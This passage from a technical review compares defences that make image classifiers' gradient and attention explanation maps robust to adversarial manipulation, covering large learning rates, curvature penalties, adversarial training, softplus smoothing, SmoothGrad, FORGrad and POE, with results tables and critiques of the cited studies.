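| Training | Second derivatives | Search at each step | Attribution used |
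|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | no | yes | none |
| IG-NORM, IG-SUM-NORM | yes | yes | Integrated Gradients from the image to its neighbour |
| ART | yes | yes | gradient |
| AAT | yes | yes | Integrated Gradients from a black image |
| ATEX | no | no, random samples | SmoothGrad of the original network |

The search computes second derivatives at every step, which multiplies the compute that training needs. Each step for AAT has to differentiate a sum of gradients along a path, whereas ART needs only the gradients of two classes. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* estimates that explicit curvature penalties and adversarial training make training about four times slower.

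All five designs modify the network but not the attribution method. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020), a follow-up to the work of Chen and colleagues, points out that Integrated Gradients therefore still satisfies all its axioms.

But these designs don't help an auditor who has to explain a bank's existing model, or a customer who can only query one over the internet. ATEX comes closest to helping them, because it needs no labels and learns from the original network's outputs. An outsider could train the new network this way, but unless the bank deployed it, its maps would explain a copy of the bank's model, not the model itself.

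## Six defences compared on ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

Most of the defences so far were tested with their own attacks, networks and scores, so they are hard to compare. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour ran one attack against six defences on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. They trained a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention.

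Two of the defences replace the ReLUs with smoother units, one before training and the other afterwards. The third adds a penalty to the training loss. The fourth is adversarial training, which belongs here because it greatly lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). The fifth, sharpness-aware minimisation, trains a network to keep its loss low even when its weights shift slightly. The sixth is ordinary training with a much larger learning rate, the step size of each weight update. Mehrpanah and colleagues propose this defence themselves and call it *implicit curvature regularisation*.

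They call the penalty "explicit curvature regularisation", but it acts on the squared length of the gradient of the correct class's log-probability rather than on the Hessian. The comparison leaves out the Hessian penalty that Dombrowski and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, as well as IG-NORM, ART and the other methods that train directly against changes in attributions.

### How far a map can turn

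The score for each image is the result of an attack:

$$\mathcal R=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \left\|\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}-\frac{\phi(x+\delta)}{\|\phi(x+\delta)\|}\right\|-\gamma\,\big\|l(x)-l(x+\delta)\big\|.$$

Here $\phi$ is the attribution and $l$ is the vector of log-probabilities, one per class. Both maps are scaled to length 1, so the first term depends only on the angle $\alpha$ between them and equals $2\sin(\alpha/2)$. It is 0 for maps that point in the same direction, 1.41 for perpendicular maps and 2 for opposite ones. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees.

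The second term penalises the attacker only very slightly for changing the output. With $\gamma=0.0001$, shifting the log-probabilities by 10 adds a penalty of 0.001. The attacker therefore gets almost full credit for a map that changed because the prediction changed. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues criticised the first attacks on attribution maps for the same problem.

The limit $\varepsilon$ is 1, for images rescaled so that pixel values have a standard deviation of 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, alters each value by 0.0026 standard deviations, far less than one grey level. The attack on gradient explanations takes 10 steps of size 0.01. If 0.01 is the length of each step, the attack can change the image by at most 0.1, a tenth of the limit.

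### A second derivative from the log-probability

Earlier attacks on ReLU networks usually swapped in softplus units during the search, to get a second derivative that isn't zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues avoid the swap by explaining the log-probability of the predicted class,

$$l_i=z_i-\log\sum_k e^{z_k},\qquad \nabla l_i=\nabla z_i-\sum_k p_k\,\nabla z_k,$$

where $z_k$ are the class scores and $p_k$ the probabilities. Inside a linear region the gradients $\nabla z_k$ are constant, but the probabilities still vary with the input, so $\nabla l_i$ varies too. Its derivative is, up to sign, the matrix that Wang and colleagues used for their training penalty. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) derives this formula and ignores the kinks, on the grounds that they take up no volume.

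This makes it possible to attack the deployed network directly, but the attacker sees only some of the ways in which the map can change. With two classes,

$$\nabla l_1=(1-p_1)\,(\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2).$$

Inside a linear region, this vector changes only in length, and $\mathcal R$ measures only direction. With ten classes, the direction can change inside a region, but only when the nine other classes' probabilities shift relative to one another. The attack may cross kinks, but it can't search for them. The sensitivities of the ReLU networks are therefore lower bounds, and a search with softplus units might find larger changes.

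### The results

The table gives validation accuracy and the average sensitivity of the plain gradient map, measured on 500 images. The number after ± is the spread.

| Defence | ResNet-50 accuracy | ResNet-50 sensitivity | ViT accuracy | ViT sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 ± 3% | 0.61 ± 0.5 | 67 ± 1% | 0.11 ± 0.1 |
| Smooth units before training | 75 ± 5% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 63 ± 2% | 0.07 ± 0.0 |
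| Smooth units swapped in afterwards | 10 ± 0% | 0.00 ± 0.0 | 59 ± 1% | 0.06 ± 0.0 |
| Explicit penalty | 84 ± 3% | 0.11 ± 0.3 | 74 ± 2% | 0.08 ± 0.1 |
| Adversarial training | 78 ± 2% | 0.21 ± 0.3 | 68 ± 1% | 0.08 ± 0.0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79 ± 4% | 0.30 ± 0.5 | 66 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.1 |
| Large learning rate | 83 ± 2% | 0.10 ± 0.2 | 73 ± 1% | 0.07 ± 0.0 |

The smooth units are softplus with $\beta=1$ in ResNet-50 and GELU, another smooth version of the ReLU, in the transformer.

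The large learning rate does about as well as the explicit penalty on both networks and adds no computation. The penalty makes training about four times slower, because each step has to differentiate an input gradient with respect to the weights. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimisation need a second forward and backward pass at every step.

The spreads matter as much as the averages. Sensitivity can't fall below zero, so an average of 0.10 with a spread of 0.2 suggests that most maps barely changed while a few changed a lot. An attacker who can choose the image would choose one whose map changes a lot.

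The "no defence" row is a weak baseline. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained ResNet-50 at a learning rate of 0.5 in the last row and 0.005 in all the others. They used the lower rate because several of the defences diverge at higher rates. The higher rate also improved accuracy by 6 points, so tuning the learning rate for accuracy alone might have produced the steadier maps. Both accuracies are low for Imagenette, on which the standard network in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reached 96.3%.

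The transformer's baseline is also unusual. Vision transformers normally use GELU, but Mehrpanah and colleagues gave theirs ReLUs so that they could test the effect of changing the units. The starting point for a normal transformer is therefore the second row, with a sensitivity of 0.07. The large learning rate gives the same sensitivity but higher accuracy, at 73% compared with 63%. A single large rate made the transformer's training diverge, so the researchers used 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for the final classification layer.

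Adversarial training may have done poorly because the training perturbations were so small. For ResNet-50, they were limited to 0.0001, which is less than a hundredth of a grey level even if the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Bhusal and colleagues allowed a full grey level on Imagenette and got steadier maps under random noise, but accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%. When they measured how much the map changes relative to the change in class scores, adversarial training made gradient maps slightly less stable, at 2.88 compared with 2.74 (lower is better). *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?* (2024) also reports CIFAR-10 results that contradict the assumption that a robust classifier has robust explanations.

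### Random noise against the attack

Mehrpanah and colleagues repeated the test with random perturbations in place of the attack. For gradient maps on ResNet-50, the results were:

| Defence | Attack | Random perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Softplus before training | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.19 |
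| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.15 |

In four rows, including the one for the large learning rate, random perturbations changed the map more than the attack did. If both were the same size, the attack should have changed it more, because it is designed to find the worst perturbation. Either the random perturbations were larger or the attack got stuck. If it got stuck, the drop from 0.61 to 0.10 partly reflects the difficulty of searching for a damaging perturbation rather than greater robustness. A longer attack from several random starting points would show whether it got stuck.

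Sensitivity also depends on the explanation method. On the undefended ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had a sensitivity of 0.10, as low as the plain gradient's with the large learning rate. The large learning rate lowered the sensitivity of Integrated Gradients to 0.05, and adversarial training lowered it to 0.04.

### Smaller networks and datasets

The ranking changes on CIFAR-10 and on STL10, a dataset of 96 × 96 pixel photographs with few training examples. These are the sensitivities of gradient maps under attack:

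| Defence | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34, STL10 | Small ViT, CIFAR-10 | Small ViT, STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Smooth units before training | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.69 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Large learning rate | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.65 |

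Mehrpanah and colleagues say these results generally follow the Imagenette trend. The large learning rate does better than no defence in every column, but it ranks first only for the small transformer on CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18, training with softplus works three times as well, and the explicit penalty makes the maps less stable than they are with no defence.

The large learning rate comes first in their overall ranking, which adds up each method's places for accuracy and sensitivity on both Imagenette networks, computation required, and number of settings to tune. Without the last two categories, the explicit penalty would win by 7 points to 8 (fewer is better). The researchers who ran the comparison also invented the winning method and chose its competitors' settings, so a repeat by another group would be more valuable than usual.

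Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all the networks from scratch and left full ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work. They tested each defence alone and without weight decay. Dombrowski and colleagues got their best results by combining defences, and none of their CIFAR-10 networks without weight decay reached 86.5% accuracy.

### A softened copy that guesses

Swapping softplus units into the trained ResNet-50 gave the lowest sensitivity in the comparison, 0.00, but its accuracy was only 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

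$\beta$-smoothing, as Dombrowski and colleagues proposed it, leaves the original network to make the predictions, so a user who applied it to this ResNet-50 would keep the 77% accuracy. The 10% is the accuracy of the smoothed copy that produces the heatmaps. It is evidence about the heatmaps' faithfulness, because the gradients of a copy that can't tell a church from a fish have little to do with how the original network classifies images.

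The zero sensitivity is not a strength either, because a surrogate that has lost the information in the image can easily give nearly the same map for neighbouring images. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* warns that a surrogate can differ so much from its model that models with different behaviour get the same explanation.

The softplus copy probably fails because of the network's depth. At an input of 0, softplus with $\beta=1$ outputs 0.69 where a ReLU outputs 0, and such errors can build up over dozens of layers. The damage depends on the architecture and on $\beta$. On VGG-16, which has 16 layers, $\beta$-smoothed maps ranked pixels better than the plain gradient did. For DenseNet-121, Dombrowski and colleagues had to start their attack's softplus parameter at 30 instead of 10, because maps from softer copies no longer resembled the original's.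 In the transformer, replacing ReLU with GELU after training lowered accuracy by only 8 points, so that copy still computes something close to the original.

Before using a softened copy, one should check its accuracy, which takes one pass over a test set. Accuracy at chance level is enough to reject the copy, though good accuracy doesn't prove that its gradients match the original model's.

Training with softplus from the start avoids the problem, and on ResNet-50 it lowered accuracy by only 2 points. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* finds a similar advantage on a simpler Imagenette network, where training with $\beta=0.9$ roughly halved the fine detail in plain gradient maps, to 0.202. That is less detail than SmoothGrad left on the ReLU network, and this training creates no explanation gap.

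### Why a large learning rate lowers input curvature

Suppose the loss near a minimum is $\tfrac12 h\theta^2$, where $\theta$ is a single weight's distance from its best value and $h$ is the curvature. A gradient descent step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $\theta$ to $(1-\eta h)\theta$, which shrinks the distance only if $h<2/\eta$. In a sharper minimum, each step overshoots by more than the last, and training leaves the minimum. The limit on $h$ is 400 for $\eta=0.005$ and 4 for $\eta=0.5$. Training with a learning rate just below the one at which it diverges is called training near the *edge of stability*.

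With many weights and random batches of training data, a similar limit applies to the trace of a matrix $G_\theta$, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights:

$$\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\le\frac{2}{\eta}.$$

The next step goes from weights to inputs. The first layer multiplies the image $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, so the rest of the network sees only $Wx$. Any small change to the image has the same effect as some small change to $W$. If the output responds weakly to changes in $W$, it must therefore respond weakly to changes in the image as well:

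$$\|\nabla_x z\|\le\frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W z\|.$$

Mehrpanah and colleagues use a version that includes all layers. It replaces the factor $\|x\|^2/\|W\|^2$ with a sum $c(x)$ of similar ratios, one per layer. Combining the two limits gives, on average,

$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\le\frac{1}{c(x)}\cdot\frac{2}{\eta},$$

where $G_x$ is the corresponding matrix for inputs and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue. When the network is confident, $G_x$ is close to the Hessian of the log-probability. Their proposition concludes that a larger learning rate leads to lower input curvature.

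The proposition assumes that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss has continuous second derivatives, and that $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the assumption about $c(x)$ held near convergence in a three-layer network for handwritten digits. The assumption of continuous second derivatives fails at every ReLU kink. The proposition holds only on average over the randomness of training, so it can't rank two particular networks, and it doesn't cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam.

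The proof also has a gap, because it compares two upper bounds on curvature, and lowering an upper bound doesn't necessarily lower the curvature itself. The conclusion follows only if the bounds stay about equally tight as the learning rate changes, and the listed assumptions don't include this condition.

Even a complete proof would not cover the kinks between linear regions. If a larger learning rate halves all the class-score gradients, then at fixed probabilities the map turns half as fast inside a linear region. At a kink, the gradients on both sides halve, so the map turns through the same angle as before.

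The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the theorem. On the digit network, sensitivity fell steadily as the learning rate rose, and the effect appeared long before convergence. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) had already found that digit classifiers trained with larger learning rates have more robust test accuracy. On ResNet-50, however, very large rates made the maps less stable again.

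### Attention maps under softmax

Users of transformers often look at attention instead of gradients. Each layer computes a score for every pair of patches, and a softmax turns each patch's scores into positive weights that sum to 1. An attention map displays these weights as a heatmap, showing where the network gets information. Its stability doesn't depend on the curvature of the output.

With two patches, the softmax is a sigmoid, $s$. The first patch gets weight $s(kd)$, where $d$ is the first patch's score minus the second's and $k$ is the scale of the layer's weights. If an attacker can move $d$ from −0.1 to 0.1, then with $k=1$ the first patch's weight rises from 0.475 to 0.525, and the map hardly changes. With $k=50$, it rises from 0.007 to 0.993, and the map reverses.

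Mehrpanah and colleagues state this in terms of entropy, which is 0 when all attention is on one patch and about 5.3 when it is spread evenly over 196 patches. If a layer can't reach low entropy, all its possible maps are nearly even, so no attack can change them much. Larger learning rates produce larger weights in the attention layers, which lets the entropy fall further. Raising the learning rate steadies gradient maps but can therefore destabilise attention maps. The theorem limits how far apart two possible maps can be, but it does not determine how much an attack will change the map for a particular image.

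To test whether the softmax is responsible, they replaced it with *kernel attention*, which applies a function such as GELU to the numbers used to compute the attention scores and multiplies the results, without forcing the weights to sum to 1. The table shows the sensitivity of five attention maps on Imagenette. Rollout and flow trace attention through several layers, and AttGrad combines attention with gradients.

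| Map | Softmax, normal rate | Softmax, large rate | Kernel, normal rate | Kernel, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Average of layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| AttGrad | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

The large learning rate improved none of the maps under softmax and made rollout almost three times as sensitive. Under kernel attention, it improved three of the five but made AttGrad worse. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude that kernel attention restores the benefit of a large learning rate, which is true of those three maps. But kernel attention also made most maps much less stable to begin with, and even with the large rate, four of the five are more sensitive than under softmax at the normal rate.

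Removing the softmax alone is also not enough. The improvement appeared with GELU but not with ReLU, softplus or two other activation functions, and Mehrpanah and colleagues don't know why. Entropy can't be the whole explanation, because the large rate had opposite effects in two cases where the average entropy was almost at its maximum. It raised the sensitivity of kernel rollout from 0.12 to 0.61 on STL10, and lowered the sensitivity of the last layer's softmax map from 0.91 to 0.00 on CIFAR-10.

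Adversarial training gave the most stable softmax maps on Imagenette for four of the five methods, with an average entropy of 5.27, practically the maximum. The maps are stable because they weight nearly every patch equally, so they reveal almost nothing about which parts of the image mattered. Kernel attention gives more concentrated maps, but a network that uses it can't reuse the weights of existing pretrained transformers.

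## Smoothed explanations under other input changes, and their faithfulness

Most attacks on attribution maps add a small amount to each pixel value. Slight movements of an image's contents or shifts in its colours can also be hard to notice, but they alter many pixel values considerably. In *On Smoothed Explanations* (2022), Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested smoothed maps against such changes. They also measured the maps' quality, because smoothing might remove detail that the model uses.

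### Shifted and recoloured images

Ajalloeian and colleagues tested two groups of defences. They tested SmoothGrad, Uniform Gradient and $\beta$-smoothing, which leave the network as it is, on a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, they tested two defences that change the training: adversarial training with pixel changes of up to 8 grey levels, and CURE, the curvature penalty that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2018. They did not include Wang and colleagues' Smooth Surface Regularization. According to Ajalloeian's 2023 thesis, *Advances in Interpretable Machine Learning*, the team could not reproduce the method's published results with the public code.

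Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues introduced the attack, which steers an image's explanation map towards that of an unrelated image. Ajalloeian and colleagues ran it first with additive changes only, then added small spatial distortions, and finally added recolouring. They scored each attack by the cosine distance between the manipulated map and its target, where a lower distance means a more successful attack. They also measured how visible the changes were with LPIPS, a learned estimate of how different two images look, because an attack that combines more kinds of change could otherwise score better simply by altering the image more.

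On VGG-16, $\beta$-smoothing resisted additive changes best, averaged over 320 images. But when the attacker combined additive changes with the other kinds, the $\beta$-smoothing maps came almost as close to the target as plain gradient maps did, and the images looked no more altered than with additive changes alone. SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient maps already came close to the target under additive changes, although the attacker had to alter the image more visibly. Adding the other kinds of change made these two methods only slightly easier to manipulate.

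Adversarial training gave better protection. The combined changes moved its maps closer to the target than additive changes did, but never as close as they moved the maps of a network with standard training. CURE gave less protection against additive changes, and the combined changes made little further difference. Ajalloeian and colleagues conclude that retraining protects maps better than smoothing them afterwards. That is plausible, but the two groups of defences were also tested on different networks and datasets, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of retraining.

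### Why a curvature bound allows this

"Non-additive" describes how the attacker constructs the new image. The new image still equals the old one plus some difference, so the curvature bounds still apply. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) bound the change in the gradient by the largest Hessian norm $H^*$ times the distance between the two images. This distance measures changes in pixel values, which is not how people compare images.

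Consider a 224 × 224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a vertical edge between a black area and a white one.

| Change to the image | Distance |
|---|---|
| Every value changes by one grey level | 1.5 |
| One colour channel rises by 0.05 everywhere | 11 |
| The edge moves sideways by one pixel | 26 |

All three changes are slight, but the bound allows the explanation to change 17 times as much when the edge moves as when every value changes by one grey level. To give the same protection in both cases, $H^*$ would have to be 17 times smaller. That can reduce accuracy, which fell by 5.5 points in the CIFAR-10 experiments when a Hessian penalty lowered the average Hessian norm from 17.7 to 0.4.

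Sarpong and Commey call a Lipschitz condition the mathematical fix for manipulated explanations. The condition limits how much the explanation map can change per unit of distance between inputs, so it works only for input changes that are small in the chosen distance. Formal guarantees share this restriction. For example, those in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) cover changes within a stated Euclidean distance.

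Maps should not have to stay the same under small shifts. If a dog moves one pixel to the left, a good map of the dog moves too, and the two maps can differ greatly pixel by pixel even though the reader learns the same thing from both. The changes in the experiment cannot be justified this way, because the attacker steered the maps towards the map of an unrelated image.

### Better and worse than the plain gradient

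Ajalloeian and colleagues compared the quality of the maps in four ways. The first test replaces the network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting at the output. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the model should change. When only the top layers were random, smoothed VGG-16 maps stayed more similar to the originals than plain gradient maps did. The maps of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 looked almost the same. Ajalloeian and colleagues therefore consider such maps unhelpful for finding out why a model made a mistake.

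The second test used 60 photographs that each contain two objects the network can recognise. For each object's class, it measured the share of the 20 highest-scoring pixels that lie inside that object. The third is the Gini index, which is 0 if all scores have the same size and approaches 1 if a few pixels have nearly all of the total. The fourth is infidelity, which is measured here by removing squares from the image and is better when lower.

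| VGG-16 map | Top pixels inside main object | Top pixels inside second object | Gini index | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 2.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 2.21 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 2.20 |
| $\beta$-smoothing | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 1.84 |

SmoothGrad and Uniform Gradient spread the scores over more pixels and are worse at locating the second object. Their infidelity is only 2 to 3% lower, on 200 images whose individual scores vary widely. $\beta$-smoothing does better, with more concentrated maps and about a fifth less infidelity. Ajalloeian and colleagues rate it as worse than the plain gradient at distinguishing classes. However, it is slightly better on the main object and slightly worse on the second, and 60 photographs are too few to conclude much from such small differences.

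Retraining the networks seems to improve faithfulness much more. On CIFAR-10, infidelity was 5.69 with standard training, 1.56 with adversarial training and 0.59 with CURE. Adversarial training also raised the Gini index from 0.54 to 0.71, while CURE left it unchanged.

However, infidelity depends on the scale of the network's output. Dividing all outputs by $c$ also divides the gradients by $c$ and infidelity by $c^2$, but doesn't change the predicted classes or the pattern of the map. Shrinking the outputs by a factor of 3.1 would produce CURE's entire improvement. Dividing each score by the average squared change in that network's output would remove this effect and allow a fair comparison between networks.

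### Fine detail in the map and in the model

A function of one variable shows what smoothing can remove:

$$f(x)=x+0.01\,\sin(1000x).$$

The output is almost a straight line, with a ripple that never changes it by more than 0.01, but its slope is $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11. Differentiating a wave of frequency $\omega$ multiplies its height by $\omega$, so gradients exaggerate fine detail. SmoothGrad multiplies that wave's contribution to the gradient by $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.01$, this practically removes the ripple, and the slope becomes 1 everywhere.

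| Step from $x=0$ | Actual change in output | Plain gradient predicts | SmoothGrad predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0094 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The plain gradient is more accurate for the tiny step, and SmoothGrad is more accurate for the larger one.

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* argues that gradient maps look grainy because ReLU networks contain similarly fine detail. A ReLU's sharp kink contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Softplus rounds the kink over a width of roughly $1/\beta$, which suppresses frequencies far above $\beta$.

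"Frequency" here can mean how rapidly the output varies as pixel values change, or how rapidly the map varies from one pixel to the next. According to a theorem in the paper, the two are linked for data such as images, where neighbouring pixels are correlated, so a network with more high-frequency content also has more fine detail in its gradient maps. The proof approximates the network with kernel methods and treats the image as continuous, so the theorem is only a guide to real networks. In experiments that support it, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with different values of $\beta$ on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with ten random seeds per dataset. On average, sharper units produced maps with more fine detail.

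They measure this detail by the *expected frequency* of a map $\phi$,

$$\mathrm{EF}(\phi)=\int\omega\,S_\phi(\omega)\,d\omega,$$

where $S_\phi(\omega)$ is the share of the map's power at frequency $\omega$. A blurry map has a low expected frequency and a speckled one has a high expected frequency.

The explanation gap between the model $f$ and its smooth surrogate $\tilde f$ can also be written in terms of frequencies. With $\hat f(\omega)$ for the strength of frequency $\omega$ in $f$, it becomes

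$$\mathcal G(f,\tilde f)\propto\int\omega^2\,\big|\hat f(\omega)-\hat{\tilde f}(\omega)\big|^2\,d\omega.$$

The factor $\omega^2$ gives fine detail a large weight. In the ripple example, the outputs of the model and its smoothed version never differ by more than 0.01, but the squared difference between their slopes averages 50.

The experiments use the change in expected frequency as a stand-in for the gap:

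$$\Delta\mathrm{EF}=\big|\mathrm{EF}(\nabla f)-\mathrm{EF}(\phi)\big|.$$

The first row of the table gives the expected frequency of the plain gradient maps, and the other rows give $\Delta\mathrm{EF}$. All values are multiplied by 10,000. The first two networks are small convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, and the other two are pretrained on ImageNet.

| | ReLU network | Softplus network, $\beta=0.9$ | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
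|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, expected frequency | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad, gap | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Integrated Gradients, gap | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Guided backpropagation, gap | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT, gap | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM, gap | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

SmoothGrad removes about a quarter of the expected frequency on the small ReLU network, but only 6% on ResNet-50 and less than 1% on the vision transformer, so the gap matters much less on some networks than on others. SmoothGrad removes almost nothing when the network is trained with softplus units. Guided backpropagation probably has no gap on the softplus network or the transformer, because it only modifies ReLUs and neither network has any.

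Grad-CAM has the largest gap on three of the four networks. It computes a coarse map from a late layer and enlarges it to the size of the image, so the map shows little fine detail.

$\Delta\mathrm{EF}$ ignores shifts, which the paper presents as an advantage, but this means that moving the whole heatmap from a dog to the sky would not change the measured gap. The derivation also assumes that a surrogate changes only the high frequencies, but the softplus surrogate for the maximum function has the wrong slopes even far from the kink.

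### Is the detail noise?

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Saliency Strikes Back* that much of the fine detail in the gradient is noise that users are better off without. In a ResNet-50, they traced it mainly to max-pooling layers, which shrink the image by keeping only the largest value in each small window. Fine detail increased sharply at these layers, even in an untrained network, and replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced it.

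Their method, FORGrad, removes high frequencies from the gradient before computing the map. For each network and explanation method, it uses the cut-off that gives the best faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet images. They then tested it on 1,280 others. The score is the network's confidence as pixels are added to a blank image in order of importance, minus its confidence as pixels are removed in the same order.

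| ResNet-50 map | Faithfulness, unfiltered | Faithfulness, filtered | Seconds per 100 maps, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |

RISE, which uses only the model's outputs, scored 0.41 but needed 626 seconds. Muzellec and colleagues also found that a filtered gradient approximates the model's response to small input changes nearly as well as the full gradient, while a shuffled gradient does much worse. Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, also address rapidly changing gradients by smoothing them, and seek a method that needs less computation than SmoothGrad's random sampling.

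*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* argues the opposite, that the detail comes from the structure of the network and hiding it changes which function the map explains. Max-pooling is a good test of the two positions. If a pixel's value isn't the largest in its window, changing it slightly doesn't affect the layer's output, so its derivative is correctly zero. The resulting checkerboard pattern also appears in untrained networks, so it reveals little about what the network has learned, but it still accurately describes how the network responds to tiny changes.

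The faithfulness scores are inconclusive because they come from adding and removing many pixels, which are large changes. A second measure correlates the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. For the plain gradient, it barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the second measure, which gives random maps higher scores when they contain more fine detail. But the first measure could have the opposite bias, and they acknowledge that new metrics might change their results.

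Much of the disagreement arises because users care about input changes of different sizes. Someone who wants to know which part of a photograph led the network to classify it as a dog can treat fine detail in the map as noise. An auditor who wants to know whether altering a few pixels could change the decision needs that detail, because a blurred map may hide those pixels.

### Does robustness have to cost faithfulness?

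Tan and Tian (2023) prove in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without any loss of faithfulness. For other models, smoothing with a kernel makes explanations more robust but can make them less faithful. Tan and Tian prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support it with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

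"Free" refers only to the explanation step. Making the model robust can reduce its accuracy, as strong Hessian penalties did on CIFAR-10.

The trade-off also depends on the definition of faithfulness. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* points out that Tan and Tian's metric reduces to matching the model's gradient if the perturbations are Gaussian and the similarity measure is Euclidean distance. In that case the plain gradient is perfectly faithful, so any smoothing that changes it reduces faithfulness. Infidelity compares the map with the effect of larger input changes, which is why Ajalloeian and colleagues could find that smoothing improved both robustness and faithfulness.

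Smoothing doesn't even guarantee more robustness. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* tested SmoothGrad on simple functions, and its behaviour follows from short calculations. For $f(x)=x^3$, the average gradient under Gaussian noise is

$$\mathbb E\big[3(x+\varepsilon)^2\big]=3x^2+3\sigma^2.$$

When smoothing shifts every explanation by the same amount, the differences between explanations don't change, so the explanations become less faithful to the gradient without becoming more robust. For $f(x)=e^x$, SmoothGrad multiplies every gradient by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, which makes the explanations less faithful and less robust. Smoothing does improve robustness for a wave such as $\sin x$, because averaging over noisy inputs flattens its ups and downs.

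The paper's own method, POE, lets the user set the trade-off directly. For a set of inputs $x_n$, it chooses explanations $w_n$ that minimise

$$\lambda_F\sum_n\|w_n-\nabla f(x_n)\|^2+\lambda_R\sum_{n<m}S_{nm}\,\|w_n-w_m\|^2,$$

where $S_{nm}$ says how similar two inputs are. The first term rewards faithfulness to the gradient and the second rewards similar explanations for similar inputs. Suppose two very similar inputs have gradients $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, as on either side of the kink in the maximum function. With $S=1$ and equal weights, the explanations become $(2/3,\,1/3)$ and $(1/3,\,2/3)$. As $\lambda_R$ grows, both approach $(1/2,\,1/2)$.

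POE can also reward smoothness, meaning similar scores for neighbouring pixels within one map. SmoothGrad can't control this separately from robustness. On the simple functions, POE covered the whole range of best possible trade-offs, while SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes got worse on both properties as their settings changed. But these experiments weighted all pairs of inputs equally, however far apart, and the main experiments include no attacker. The results show that a user can choose the balance explicitly, but they don't show that the chosen maps would withstand manipulation.

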